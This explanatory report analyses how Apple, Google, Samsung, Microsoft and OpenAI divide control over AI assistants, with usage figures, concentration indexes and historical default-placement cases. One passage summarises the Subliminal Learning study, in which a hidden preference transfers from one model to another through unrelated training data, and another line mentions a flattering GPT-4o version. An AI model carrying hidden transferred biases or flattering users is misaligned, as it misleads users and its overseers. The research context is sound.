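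OpenAI had hoped for a "halo effect" from Apple's promotion and for new subscribers. In a September 2026 court filing, it described a slow first month, after which it cut its forecast of weekly users. TechRadar's *‘Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage’* quotes the filing's description of the integration as "dramatically underperforming" by the summer of 2025. OpenAI's executives also worried that Apple would soon find another AI partner, according to 凤凰网's *关系是这样破裂的？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

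OpenAI had a reason to make the placement sound worthless, because Elon Musk's company xAI was suing it and Apple, arguing that their deal harmed competition. But OpenAI had already made similar complaints outside court. MacRumors' *OpenAI Considering Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Strained' Siri Partnership* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, describes OpenAI's objections that people had to say the word "ChatGPT" to get its answers and that Siri showed less information than the ChatGPT app. OpenAI tried to renegotiate but failed. Its lawyers considered accusing Apple of breach of contract, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is preparing to sue Apple over a partnership*.

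Some of the low use probably had little to do with ChatGPT, since OpenAI also claims that few people used Apple Intelligence at all. Either way, OpenAI could do very little about it, because Apple designed the screens, wrote the prompts and decided how hard to promote the feature.

With Siri AI, Apple kept its arrangement with its first supplier, the maker of ChatGPT, but gave ChatGPT a smaller role. Users now have to ask for it every time. Mendes (2026) found in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* that people reached ChatGPT in a June test version of the separate Siri app by holding down the text field and tapping "Ask…".

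### The agreement with Google

Apple promised a much smarter Siri in June 2024 and took more than two years to release it. TechCabal's *From Siri AI to iOS27* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Apple sought court approval for a $250 million settlement over the missing features, covering about 36 million iPhones. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat Apple's own server model by 17–23%, and that the gap to the top models was wider on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning.

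Apple also asked OpenAI to work on the new Siri, but OpenAI declined because it felt let down by the first deal, according to JBizNews' *OpenAI Readies Legal Fight Against Apple Over ChatGPT-Siri Partnership That Never Delivered* (2026), which also relays Bloomberg's reporting. In 2025, Bloomberg said that Apple was talking to Anthropic too, and that Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year.

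Apple and Google announced a "multi-year collaboration" on 12 January 2026. Their statement, which Google published, said that Apple had found Google's technology to be "the most capable foundation" for its models. They did not disclose the price. The widely repeated figure of $1 billion a year is an estimate. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) attributes it to an earlier Bloomberg report, published while the two companies were still finalising the deal.

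Apple had planned to release the new features in March. Problems in testing forced it to consider delaying some of them until May or September, according to Bloomberg's *Apple’s Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026). Apple showed Siri AI in June and released it as a beta with iOS 27 on 14 September, eight months after announcing the deal. It added more languages on 26 October.

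Siri AI runs on a family of five Apple Foundation Models. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* quotes Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, calling them "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Apple says in its technical overview that the five models began from a common foundation and that it then trained them further with example answers and reinforcement learning. It used Google's AI chips, called TPUs, for the first stage of training.

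Apple has not explained exactly where Google's work stopped. NVIDIA describes the models as "custom-built by Apple and Google". The Next Web says the rebuilt Siri runs on a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Both accounts could be true if Google worked more on the largest model than on the small ones, but Apple hasn't confirmed that.

Two of Apple's five models run on the device and two run on Apple chips in its data centres. The fifth and most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Apple uses it for complex reasoning and for tasks in which the assistant operates other software. Apple therefore depends on Google's computers for the requests its other models handle least well.

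Some requests pass through machines that Google owns, but Apple has designed the system so that Google can't read them. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, an iPhone will trust a server only if it runs software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Apple keeps a permanent record of the Google hardware involved and promises to publish the software so that outside researchers can inspect it. Some protections were missing when Apple announced the system in June, and Apple planned to add them over the summer. Google confirmed in January that it would not receive Apple users' data, according to AppleInsider (2026).

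If the protections work, Google earns a fee but learns nothing from what people ask Siri, so it doesn't gain the self-reinforcing advantage that it gets from search queries.

### What an owner can change and what training leaves behind

The quickest way for a device company to adapt another company's model is to change its standing instructions, the text the model receives with every request. The device company can use them to set a tone, give the assistant a name or forbid a topic, and can rewrite them in an afternoon. It can also add a separate filter to block some requests and answers, and choose which documents or websites the model draws on. Further training changes the model itself, but it takes longer and requires access that the supplier may not grant.

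Instructions can't reliably remove behavior a model learned in training, as OpenAI found with its flattering version of GPT-4o. A phone maker using that version could have rewritten the instructions itself, but would have had to wait for OpenAI to restore the older model.

Apple can go further than that because it trains the models itself. Its human graders judge answers on truthfulness, presentation and how well they follow instructions. They preferred the new main server model on 64.7% of prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 8.7%. Apple also has its own list of sensitive topics, separate filter models for different languages, and native speakers who try to provoke bad answers. These methods should catch a rude answer or a dangerous recipe, but they are less likely to catch a slight tendency to favour one kind of source or one side of an argument, since each answer can look reasonable by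 itself.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows how a tendency of that kind could survive distillation. The researchers instructed one model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained a second model on those lists. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12%, even though no list mentioned an animal. The effect appeared when both models had started from the same base model, but generally did not when they had started from different ones. It is therefore a larger concern for Siri if the "common foundation" of Apple's models was itself a Gemini model. Apple has not disclosed whether it was. Ordinary distillation can pass on habits more directly, because the answers used for training contain them.

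### Samsung and Microsoft

Samsung has much less influence over the answers. It controls the side button on Galaxy phones, and in January 2025 it made a long press open Gemini instead of Bixby, its own assistant. Peter Fitzgerald, a Google vice president, testified in the search case that April that Google had started paying Samsung to preinstall Gemini. Samsung received a fixed monthly amount per device and a share of the Gemini app's advertising revenue, under a contract of at least two years. A court has since limited such contracts to one year.

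Samsung can sell the default assistant position on its phones again. In February 2026 it announced that it was building in an assistant from the AI search company Perplexity, which users call by saying "Hey Plex", and it still offers Bixby. But Gemini users on Galaxy phones sign in to a Google account, which stores their conversations. If Samsung gave the button to Perplexity, they could open the Gemini app and carry on. Google would lose the people who use whatever the button opens, but it could keep many of those who had come to rely on Gemini, so the two companies share control of the default. Samsung also needs Google for Android and its app store, so a complete break is unlikely.

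Microsoft can change suppliers fastest because Copilot already has more than one. The agreement Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 gives Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, so OpenAI can't threaten to cut it off at short notice. The agreement also lets Microsoft pursue artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work) without OpenAI. The earlier contract had prevented this, which for years let OpenAI limit how far its largest customer could replace it.

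| | Siri AI | Gemini on a Galaxy phone | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets instructions and tone | Apple | Google | Microsoft |
| Who decides what the assistant refuses | Apple, through training and filters | Google | Microsoft through its filters, and each supplier through training |
| Who chooses the sources | Apple | Google | Microsoft; the employer controls which work files are available |
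| Who can end the deal, and how fast | Terms undisclosed; the new Siri took eight months from announcement to release | Samsung or Google when the contract ends; the user can reassign the button in minutes | Microsoft can move work to another supplier already in Copilot; its rights to OpenAI's models run until 2032 |
| What the supplier's training still determines | Abilities and habits passed on from Gemini, to an unknown extent | Everything, since Google also owns the product | Knowledge, reasoning and habits that instructions don't override |

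Users rarely see how control is divided. An employee who gets a strange refusal from Copilot cannot easily tell whether it comes from Microsoft's filter, Anthropic's training or the employer's settings. Microsoft can find out, but it may need the supplier to fix the problem.

### Does the power to switch discipline suppliers?

A model supplier has less bargaining power when the device company has a good second choice. Suppose the best model is worth $10 per user per year to a phone maker, the second best is worth $8, and each costs its supplier $3 to provide. The second supplier would accept as little as $3, which would leave the phone maker $5 better off, so the best supplier can charge no more than $5. Once the phone maker has built its assistant around the best model, switching might cost it $2 per user, which would raise the limit to $7. If the second supplier refuses to deal, and the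 phone maker's own model would leave it only $1 better off, the limit is $9.

Apple was in roughly that last position in 2025. Its own model was weak, OpenAI had declined and Anthropic was expensive. If the $1 billion estimate is about right, though, Google charged Apple far less than the $20 billion it paid Apple in 2022 for search defaults. The comparison is imperfect, since search brings Google advertising revenue and supplying Siri doesn't. Google may also have accepted a low price to keep OpenAI or Anthropic out of the iPhone. But Google would probably have charged more if Apple had had no other choice.

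Apple's choices also suggest that the company that owns the device has more control than the model supplier. Apple replaced the technology behind Siri, gave ChatGPT a smaller role and kept its users. *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Apple plans to use a different supplier in China, where Alibaba has confirmed that its Qwen model will power Apple Intelligence. Baidu is also working with Apple on AI features there. But China's internet regulator had to approve the service first, so Apple can't choose its supplier there freely. Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK’d to Launch in China* (2026) adds that the approval may not cover Siri AI.

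Apple also seems to be preparing for further changes. *Siri-Unterbau* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that a developer found private interfaces in iOS 27 through which an app could replace the server model that Siri AI uses. Apple hasn't opened them to the public, and it might use them only to test its own models. Tom's Guide's *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* noted that Apple had not announced the expected option to use other chatbots within Siri.

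An owner may struggle to fix a serious fault quickly. If Apple discovered one in what its models had learned from Gemini, it could change Siri's instructions that day and retrain a model over the following weeks or months. Replacing Google would probably take much longer, judging by how long Apple has taken with the rest of the new Siri. Microsoft could respond sooner by sending requests to another company's model, provided that model didn't have the same fault.

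Google could put pressure on Apple too, but how much depends on contract terms that neither company has published. If Apple may keep the models it has already trained, most of Siri would still work without Google, and Apple would mainly lose improvements and the computers that run AFM 3 Cloud Pro. That loss would be modest while several companies' models are about equally good, but severe if Google's next model were far better than anything Apple could build or buy elsewhere, because iPhone owners would then have a reason to open the Gemini app instead of using the default assistant.

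## Use and concentration compared with standalone chatbot apps

More than a billion people use an assistant that they had to install or look up themselves. Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, said on 2 November 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Five days earlier, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had announced that the Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The totals aren't directly comparable because one is weekly and the other monthly, and neither measures how much people use the assistant or whether they act on its answers.

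### Five measures of use

Suppose a family buys a Windows laptop with Copilot on it. That adds one to the number of devices with the assistant *installed*. The daughter sees the Copilot icon in the taskbar, so Microsoft has *shown* it to her. In June she opens it once out of curiosity and sends one message, which makes her a *user* in the monthly count for June and in the weekly count for one week. She does her homework with ChatGPT and sends it forty *messages* that month. Her father asks Claude which of two mortgages is cheaper and takes the one it recommends. He has sent only three messages, but he has *relied* on the answer for a major financial decision.

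Companies mostly publish user counts. Reliance matters most for influence but is the hardest to measure, because people make most of their decisions after closing the assistant. Comscore (2026), which measures audiences by tracking a panel of volunteers, came fairly close to measuring it for credit card applications. Over three quarters, about 25% of applicants had seen an AI Overview, and roughly 5% applied directly from a page that had one, though even they may not have read it.

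The measures can rank the same products differently. In March 2026, Comscore counted 87 million desktop visitors for ChatGPT, 44 million for Copilot and 30 million for Gemini. This count leaves out phones, which makes Copilot look relatively more popular. Keys (2026), in *Comscore*, gives each assistant's share of the prompts people sent to seven assistants in the United States. From January to June, ChatGPT's share fell from 70% to 50%, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30% and Claude's from 2% to 11%. The other four assistants together had 11% in January and 9% in June. If Copilot is one of them, it had more desktop visitors than Gemini in March but received considerably fewer prompts in both January and June.

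### The latest figures

No single measure covers all five main consumer assistants, and Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a recent worldwide user count for consumer Copilot. The best current comparison of the other four comes from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates how many people use each assistant's app or website. It estimated that Claude had 245 million monthly users in May, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). It also estimated Meta AI's market share at less than 5%, according to TechDigest's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% as AI competition intensifies*.

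| Assistant | Latest figure | What it measures | Date | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Weekly users | 2 November 2026 | OpenAI, via IT之家 |
| Gemini app | More than 1 billion | Monthly users | 28 October 2026 | Alphabet, via Rijo |
| Claude | 245 million | Monthly users of the app or website | May 2026 | Sensor Tower's estimate, via Tech Newsday |
| Copilot | 44 million | Desktop visitors | March 2026 | Comscore |
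| Meta AI | Less than 5%, or under about 120 million | Share of monthly users, converted to people | May 2026 | Sensor Tower's estimate, via TechDigest |

The Meta AI figure probably covers only people who use its own app or website. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users, but he was counting people who came across it inside Meta's other apps, such as WhatsApp and Instagram. The two figures are a year apart and differ at least eightfold. Most Meta AI users apparently use it because it is in an app they already have open.

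The Copilot figure is also uncertain. In a separate ranking for the same month, Comscore (2026) counted 33.86 million US desktop visitors for ChatGPT and 44.4 million for all the major consumer chatbots combined. The figures of 87 million for ChatGPT and 44 million for Copilot must therefore be based on a broader definition of a visitor, and they are more useful for comparing the assistants than for estimating how many people use each one.

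### Where "nearly matching" came from

In August 2026 the American Economic Liberties Project, which wants the courts to ban Google from paying for default positions, wrote that Gemini had 950 million monthly users, "nearly matching ChatGPT's 1 billion". Alphabet had reported the Gemini figure with its July results. OpenAI announced on 31 July that it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

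OpenAI's billion was almost certainly a weekly figure. A day before the announcement, Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, reported from internal company data that ChatGPT was close to that milestone. The group had therefore compared Gemini's monthly users with ChatGPT's weekly users. A monthly count also includes people who didn't use the assistant in a given week, so ChatGPT's monthly total must have been higher than a billion. Sensor Tower had already estimated it at more than 1.1 billion in May, against 662 million for Gemini.

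Sensor Tower's estimate for Gemini is 288 million below the number Alphabet reported two months later. Gemini grew during those two months, but probably not by that much. Google may also be counting people who open Gemini by holding down the power button, which a firm that tracks apps and websites could miss. If so, some of the difference is people who use Gemini only as their phone's default assistant. Google could settle this by publishing its count by entry point.

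The group's claim about the trend was better supported. The group wrote that Gemini's share of consumer chatbot use had risen from 7% in December 2024 to nearly 30%, which is close to Sensor Tower's figure of 27.7% for the end of May. ChatGPT was growing slowly at the time. OpenAI had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and ChatGPT took from February to July to grow from 900 million to a billion.

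Since then ChatGPT has widened its lead again. It added about 200 million weekly users in the 60 days before Fry spoke, while Gemini added about 50 million monthly users between the July and October reports. If the trends from the first half of 2026 had continued, Gemini would have overtaken ChatGPT by now.

### ChatGPT without an operating system, Copilot with one

ChatGPT became the most widely used assistant although OpenAI has no operating system, browser or search engine with anything like Google's reach. It also competes with Google's strongest default, search. Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, said that ChatGPT's search-type queries now amount to about 20% of Google's, according to 金融界's *OpenAI消费者产品负责人称，ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿、过去60天新增约2亿* (2026). More than 100 million users pay for ChatGPT, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, and few people pay for a product they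 use only because it is the default.

A company can win a very large number of users without a default position, as ChatGPT did. But ChatGPT launched in November 2022, when phone assistants could do little beyond simple tasks such as setting timers. A newcomer today would have to draw people away from default assistants that can do the same things it does.

Claude is better evidence on that point. Its share of US prompts grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, when Gemini was already built into Android and Copilot into Windows. But Claude's growth has been less steady than ChatGPT's. Its desktop conversations rose from 1.1 million in October 2025 to nearly 40 million in April, then fell to 22.3 million in June. Sensor Tower says the web led Claude's growth. People mostly seem to have found Claude on computers, where they can open any assistant in a browser, so its growth doesn't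 show that a newcomer could do as well on phones.

Copilot, by contrast, comes with Windows but has only a small share of messages, and very few people in Zou's survey called it their main assistant. It runs mainly on OpenAI's models, so for years it offered something close to ChatGPT's technology to people who had already paid for the PC. It is not clear that better models would have increased its use, because ChatGPT had the most users and ran on similar ones.

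People don't start many conversations on Copilot, but they sent an average of 7.1 prompts in each, compared with 4.9 on ChatGPT and 4.6 on Gemini. One plausible reason they start so few is that by the time Copilot appeared in the taskbar, people who wanted a chatbot already had ChatGPT and some saved conversations in it.

Defaults may matter more for assistants than Copilot's record suggests, because Copilot is the default on PCs, where a default is easiest to ignore. A Windows user who wants ChatGPT has a keyboard and an open browser, while a phone user who is cooking or walking saves more effort by pressing one button. Use is also moving toward phones, where Microsoft has no operating system. The share of mobile users in Comscore's panel who visited an AI assistant rose from 12% in January 2025 to 29% in June 2026. The desktop share rose from 25% to 35% over the same period and was flat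 in the last few months.

### Why Gemini grew

Alphabet reported 650 million monthly users of the Gemini app in the third quarter of 2025 and more than a billion a year later, a rise of 54% by Rijo's calculation. The American Economic Liberties Project attributes the growth to placement, citing Apple's use of Gemini technology in Siri and Google's payments to Samsung. The agreement with Apple can't have contributed much, because Apple released Siri AI only in mid-September, and people who talk to Siri are not using the Gemini app.

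The Samsung placement began in January 2025 and fits the timing better. Google was also moving people from Google Assistant to Gemini on other Android phones throughout the period. Both changes assigned Gemini to a button people already used, and some of those people would have become monthly users without looking for a chatbot.

Gemini's desktop conversations in Comscore's panel rose about elevenfold in a year, from 8 million to 89 million, much faster than its total number of users grew. Phone buttons can't explain this increase, because it happened on computers. Windows PCs preset Copilot, so these people reached Gemini some other way. Google could have steered some of them there with the Gemini icon in Chrome or links from its other websites. That would be a weaker form of placement, since Chrome users can ignore the icon as easily as Windows users ignore Copilot's.

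Better models could explain a good part of Gemini's 13-point gain. Google's models improved a great deal during this period, and desktop users can easily compare them with others. Claude's rise from 2% to 11% of prompts at the same time supports this explanation, because Anthropic had no comparable placement and its models were improving too.

Google released a popular image editor, known as Nano Banana, in late August 2025. Alphabet had reported 450 million monthly Gemini users that July and reported 650 million in October, the largest quarterly rise in its reported figures. Gemini's placement changed little between those dates. Its user total kept rising after the editor's novelty had worn off, which suggests that the growth didn't come only from people trying the editor briefly.

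Free users of Gemini had access to fairly strong models until 9 October 2026, when Google restricted them to Flash-Lite, its lightest model. If people used Gemini because it was a good free chatbot, many should now be leaving.

An assistant's share can rise because a competitor is shrinking. ChatGPT's desktop conversations fell 31%, from 244 million in March to 168 million in June. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, mentions people uninstalling ChatGPT after OpenAI's deal with the US Department of War, as well as the pull of Google's other products. The end of the school year may also have contributed, since Comscore saw Gemini slow down in early summer too. Guaglione (2026), in *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT*, reports that total use of AI assistants was still growing, so many of ChatGPT's desktop conversations may have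 moved to phones.

Several of these causes probably contributed to Gemini's growth, and published totals don't show how much each one added. The desktop figures and the jump in autumn 2025 are hard to reconcile with the view that Gemini grew mainly because phones opened it by default. Placement could still have been the main cause on Android.

Comparing Android phones with iPhones would help most in estimating the preset's effect, because Gemini isn't preset on iPhones. Suppose Gemini's share of messages rose from 10% to 20% on iPhones and from 10% to 35% on Android phones. The preset can't explain the 10-point rise on iPhones, and whatever caused it would presumably have added about 10 points on Android too. That leaves at most 15 of the 25 points on Android for the preset to explain. This estimate would be too high if Android users liked Gemini more for other reasons, such as how well it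 works with Google's apps.

Google could produce better evidence with data it already has. When it removed Google Assistant from phones in September 2026, the change took weeks to reach everyone, so two owners of the same phone might have received it two weeks apart for reasons unrelated to their habits. Comparing such users during that gap would show how much Gemini use the forced switch created, what kinds of requests people made, and whether they opened ChatGPT less often. Google would need to record the entry point for each request to separate people who pressed the power button from people who tapped the app.

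The next quarterly user count will be a poor substitute because it will reflect two changes made about a month apart. The forced switch should raise the count, and the restriction on free accounts should lower it.

### People who use several assistants

ChatGPT's share of users fell below half in 2026 while its number of users rose to a record, partly because people use more than one assistant. Sensor Tower calculates each product's share from the sum of all products' users, so anyone who uses two products counts twice. If ten people all use ChatGPT and five of them also start using Gemini, ChatGPT's share drops from 100% to 67%, although all ten still use it and may use it as much as before.

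Using more than one assistant seems to be common, at least among the AI users in Zou's survey, most of whom had tried a second one. This may become less common, because MediaPost's *OpenAI Loyalty Settles In, Reshapes Advertising, Marketing Funnel* reported in September 2026 that many consumers had begun to settle into routines with a preferred chatbot.

Someone who asks Gemini a few quick questions and ChatGPT everything else counts as one user of each. ChatGPT's lead is much bigger when measured by time and visits. The marketing firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of all web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Sensor Tower estimated that it had 46.4% of users four months earlier. The firms used different methods and lists of products, and Graphite may miss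 some requests that people make by holding down a phone's button. Even so, ChatGPT's users most likely return to it far more often than users of other chatbots return to theirs.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all suppliers. A single supplier with the whole market gives 100², or 10,000. Ten suppliers with 10% each give 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight, because a market with one giant and many small firms usually has less competition than one with several medium-sized firms. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

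If 70% of a country's phones run Android and open Gemini, and the other 30% are iPhones and open Siri, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of default assistants is 70² + 30², or 5,800. If both assistants run on Google's models, Google has 100% of the model layer and the HHI there is 10,000.

That 10,000 is too high for several reasons. Apple further trains the models behind Siri AI and decides what the assistant refuses, so it is much more than a reseller. Treating Apple as a separate supplier brings the figure back down to 5,800. Many iPhones don't have Siri AI because it is optional and needs a recent model. If only a third of the iPhones used it, 80% of default assistants would run on Google's technology and 20% would be the old Siri, which gives 6,800. Some Android owners have also chosen another company's assistant.

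Windows also affects concentration. Suppose that out of every 100 phones and PCs, 50 open Gemini, 25 open Siri AI and 25 open Copilot. The HHI is 3,750 for the assistants but 6,250 for the models, because Google supplies the model for 75 of the devices (Gemini and Siri AI) and OpenAI for the other 25 (Copilot).

Measured concentration at the entry point depends on who is counted as controlling the button. The HHI of 5,800 is based on counting each operating system as one owner. But Samsung assigns the side button on its own phones, and other makers could do the same. If Apple made 30% of phones, Samsung 25% and three other companies 15% each, the HHI would be 2,200. Actual concentration is somewhere between the two figures, because Android phone makers control their buttons but depend on Google for the operating system and its app store.

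For chatbots, the HHI can be calculated from actual market shares. Comscore's June figures give the three largest assistants 50%, 30% and 11%, which contribute 3,521 points (50² + 30² + 11²). The other four share 9%, which adds about 20 points if they split it equally and up to 81 if one of them has nearly all of it. The HHI was therefore between about 3,540 and 3,600, down from between 5,220 and 5,310 in January. In January, the American chatbot market was nearly as concentrated as the two phone systems in the example, but by June it was much less concentrated.

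The answer changes with the measure:

| Shares used | Period | HHI of chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users worldwide (Sensor Tower) | May 2026 | About 3,030 to 3,100 |
| US prompts (Comscore) | June 2026 | About 3,540 to 3,600 |
| US prompts without Gemini | June 2026 | About 5,390 to 5,510 |
| Web and app sessions (Graphite) | September 2026 | About 6,630 to 6,920 |

The table includes a row without Gemini because Gemini is both a chatbot that people seek out and a default assistant. Excluding it raises ChatGPT's share of the remaining prompts to 71%, so much of ChatGPT's competition comes from a company with default positions of its own. Excluding Gemini completely goes too far, since many people visit its website deliberately. The concentration of the market for chatbots that people choose is therefore probably between 3,540 and 5,510, measured by prompts.

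Most of the leading chatbots run on their makers' own models, so prompts are about as concentrated by model developer as by chatbot. The main exception is Copilot. If it received all of the remaining 9% of prompts and used only OpenAI's models, those models would handle 59% of all prompts and the HHI would rise to about 4,500, still well below any of the figures for the models behind phones' default assistants.

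Default assistants are more concentrated than chatbots at the model layer. They are also more concentrated at the product layer when chatbot use is measured by users or prompts, but when it is measured by sessions, chatbots are more concentrated than the two assistants in the phone example. The comparison is uneven because the phone figures count devices, including those whose owners never use the assistant, while the chatbot figures count people, prompts or sessions. A fair comparison would be possible if Apple and Google published how many requests their default assistants handle.

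Standalone chatbot apps and default assistants are hardly separate in how users reach them. People who choose ChatGPT or Claude on a phone still download it from a store and open it on a screen that Apple or Google controls, so a chatbot company can have most of the users without controlling any of the entry points.

The layers differ because they are hard to enter for different reasons. A new phone system needs manufacturers and a full range of apps before anyone will buy the phone, and Microsoft abandoned its phone system years ago. A company with a good model can launch a chatbot in weeks and reach people through the web, so ChatGPT's lead depends on people continuing to prefer it or being used to it. Models on phones are concentrated mostly because of one purchasing decision by Apple. If Apple moved Siri to another supplier, the HHI in the example would fall from 10,000 to 5,800 even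 if nobody changed phones.

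## How long default positions have lasted

A default position lasts in one sense if the company keeps control of the entry point, and in another if people keep using that entry point for things they care about. Microsoft has controlled which browser comes with Windows since the mid-1990s, but most people on Windows PCs now browse with Chrome, which they or somebody else had to install.

Five well-known cases, all older than the current AI assistants, ended very differently.

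| Entry point | Product placed there | How long it held the place | How much people used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset browser in Windows | Internet Explorer | Mid-1990s to 2015, when Microsoft moved to Edge | Over 90% of browsing around 2001, about half by 2010 |
| Search box in Apple's Safari browser | Google | Exclusive from 2005, for over twenty years | Google's share of all US searches rose from 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020 |
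| Chat and meetings in Microsoft's office suite | Teams | Since 2017 | More daily users than Slack within about two years |
| Windows taskbar | Cortana | 2015 to 2023 | About 145 million monthly users at one point, by Microsoft's count |
| Side button on Samsung Galaxy phones | Bixby | 2017 to January 2025 | Samsung gave the long press to Gemini |

### Internet Explorer's rise and fall

Netscape Navigator was the leading browser when Microsoft began including Internet Explorer with Windows. In January 1997, Navigator accounted for 77% of hits on a set of monitored websites and Internet Explorer for 20%. By August 1998, Navigator had fallen to 48% and Internet Explorer had risen to 49%, according to the court findings published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2006).

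In *How did Microsoft get ahead of the competition*, Jackson (1999), the judge in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, thought the shift from Navigator to Internet Explorer would probably not have happened if Internet Explorer had stayed worse. By late 1996 the average user saw little difference between them, but Internet Explorer never became so much better that a large share of Navigator's users felt they needed it. Its gains probably came in large part from people who were new to the web and had nothing to compare it with. Internet Explorer accounted for 57% of the growth in hits between the first and third quarters of 1998.

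According to findings published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2006), Microsoft's executives doubted that a free browser comparable to Netscape's Navigator would be enough, because Navigator had a huge base of users and a name "nearly synonymous with the Web". They believed they also had to restrict Netscape's access to distribution. Internet Explorer's rise therefore can't be credited to its default position alone.

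After winning the browser war, Microsoft let Internet Explorer stagnate, and version 7 came out five years after version 6. Mozilla released Firefox during that gap, in November 2004, and Google launched Chrome in September 2008. By September 2010, Internet Explorer's worldwide share had fallen to 49.87% by StatCounter's figures but was still almost 60% by NetApplications', as Fortune's *Chrome explodes at the expense of IE* (2010) reported. Chrome narrowly overtook it in May 2012, with 32.43% against 32.12%, according to The Next Web's *Chrome overtakes Internet Explorer as most used browser* (2012), though Internet Explorer was still well ahead in the United States.

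Internet Explorer was the most used browser for roughly thirteen years, and it was still the Windows default when it lost the lead. Legal action probably helped its rivals somewhat. A US settlement in 2002 protected PC makers that promoted other browsers, and in March 2010 Microsoft began showing European users a browser choice screen. But the choice screen was introduced only about six months before Internet Explorer's worldwide share fell below half on StatCounter's figures, so it can't explain most of the decline.

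### Google in Safari, and three Microsoft and Samsung products

Google has been Safari's default search engine for longer than Internet Explorer led the browser market, although Google doesn't own Safari. Google's first licence let Apple preset other search engines as well. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Google began paying Apple a share of its advertising revenue in 2005 to be the only preset search engine, because it worried that Yahoo might replace it. Apple asked in 2009 and again in 2012 for the option to make another search engine the default and still receive the money, but Google refused and Apple kept it as the default.

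Apple controls the default search setting in Safari, and Google pays to hold it. Google's long stay shows that a company can keep a paid default position for many years when it has a good product and can outbid everyone else. It isn't evidence that Google could have stayed if Apple had wanted to remove it.

The Safari search box also became much more valuable after 2005, because the iPhone went on sale in 2007 and brought many people to Safari. It may now be losing value. Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified in May 2025 that Safari searches had fallen the month before for the first time, and blamed AI. Google responded that total queries from Apple devices were still growing. Both statements could be true if people had moved from Safari to Google's own app. In that case, Google would have kept the searches, but Safari's search box would matter less.

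Slack, a workplace chat program, launched about three years before Microsoft Teams. In July 2019, a little over two years after adding Teams to its business subscriptions, Microsoft reported that Teams had 13 million daily users, compared with the 10 million Slack had last reported. Teams also handles video meetings, so its growth during the pandemic overstates how many firms gave up Slack for it.

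Cortana, Microsoft's earlier voice assistant, sat beside the Start button on every new Windows 10 PC. The search box there was also Cortana's, so it is unclear how many of the users Microsoft counted wanted an assistant. Microsoft retired the Windows app in August 2023 without anything like the protests over GPT-4o's retirement. It still controlled the taskbar, and the next month it began adding Copilot to Windows.

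Samsung gave Bixby its own button on the Galaxy S8 in 2017, before the assistant could take voice commands in English. Some owners installed apps that made the button open something else. Samsung released updates that stopped those apps from working, but this didn't make people use Bixby. Samsung didn't let people reassign the button until 2019.

### Why some lasted

Placement worked best for products that were about as good as the alternatives. Internet Explorer matched Navigator in quality before it overtook it in usage, and most people who compared Google with Bing preferred Google. Cortana and Bixby failed at simple requests, which users notice at once. Internet Explorer's later decline suggests that a default can survive a quality gap for several years, but not indefinitely once people hear about something clearly better.

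Leaving a default browser also became easier. A 10-megabyte browser took about 46 minutes to download over a 28.8-kilobit modem in the 1990s, but 40 seconds over a 2-megabit connection ten years later. People could install Chrome without their colleagues' agreement. Workplace chat is much harder to leave than a browser because an employee who prefers Slack can't do much with it while everyone else is on Teams.

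Google's search engine improved as people used it, and its advertising revenue paid for the next default-placement contract. Internet Explorer had neither advantage, because browsing data does little to improve a browser and Microsoft gave it away. AI assistants probably fall somewhere between the two. Their makers can learn from users' ratings and corrections, but Anthropic built a competitive model with a small fraction of ChatGPT's users.

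A company's default position on one kind of device can lose importance when people spend their time on another. The move to phones had opposite effects on Google and Microsoft. Google was already the default search engine in Safari when Apple put Safari on the iPhone. Microsoft's control of Windows didn't give it a default position on phones, and after its own phones failed, Cortana was just another app to download.

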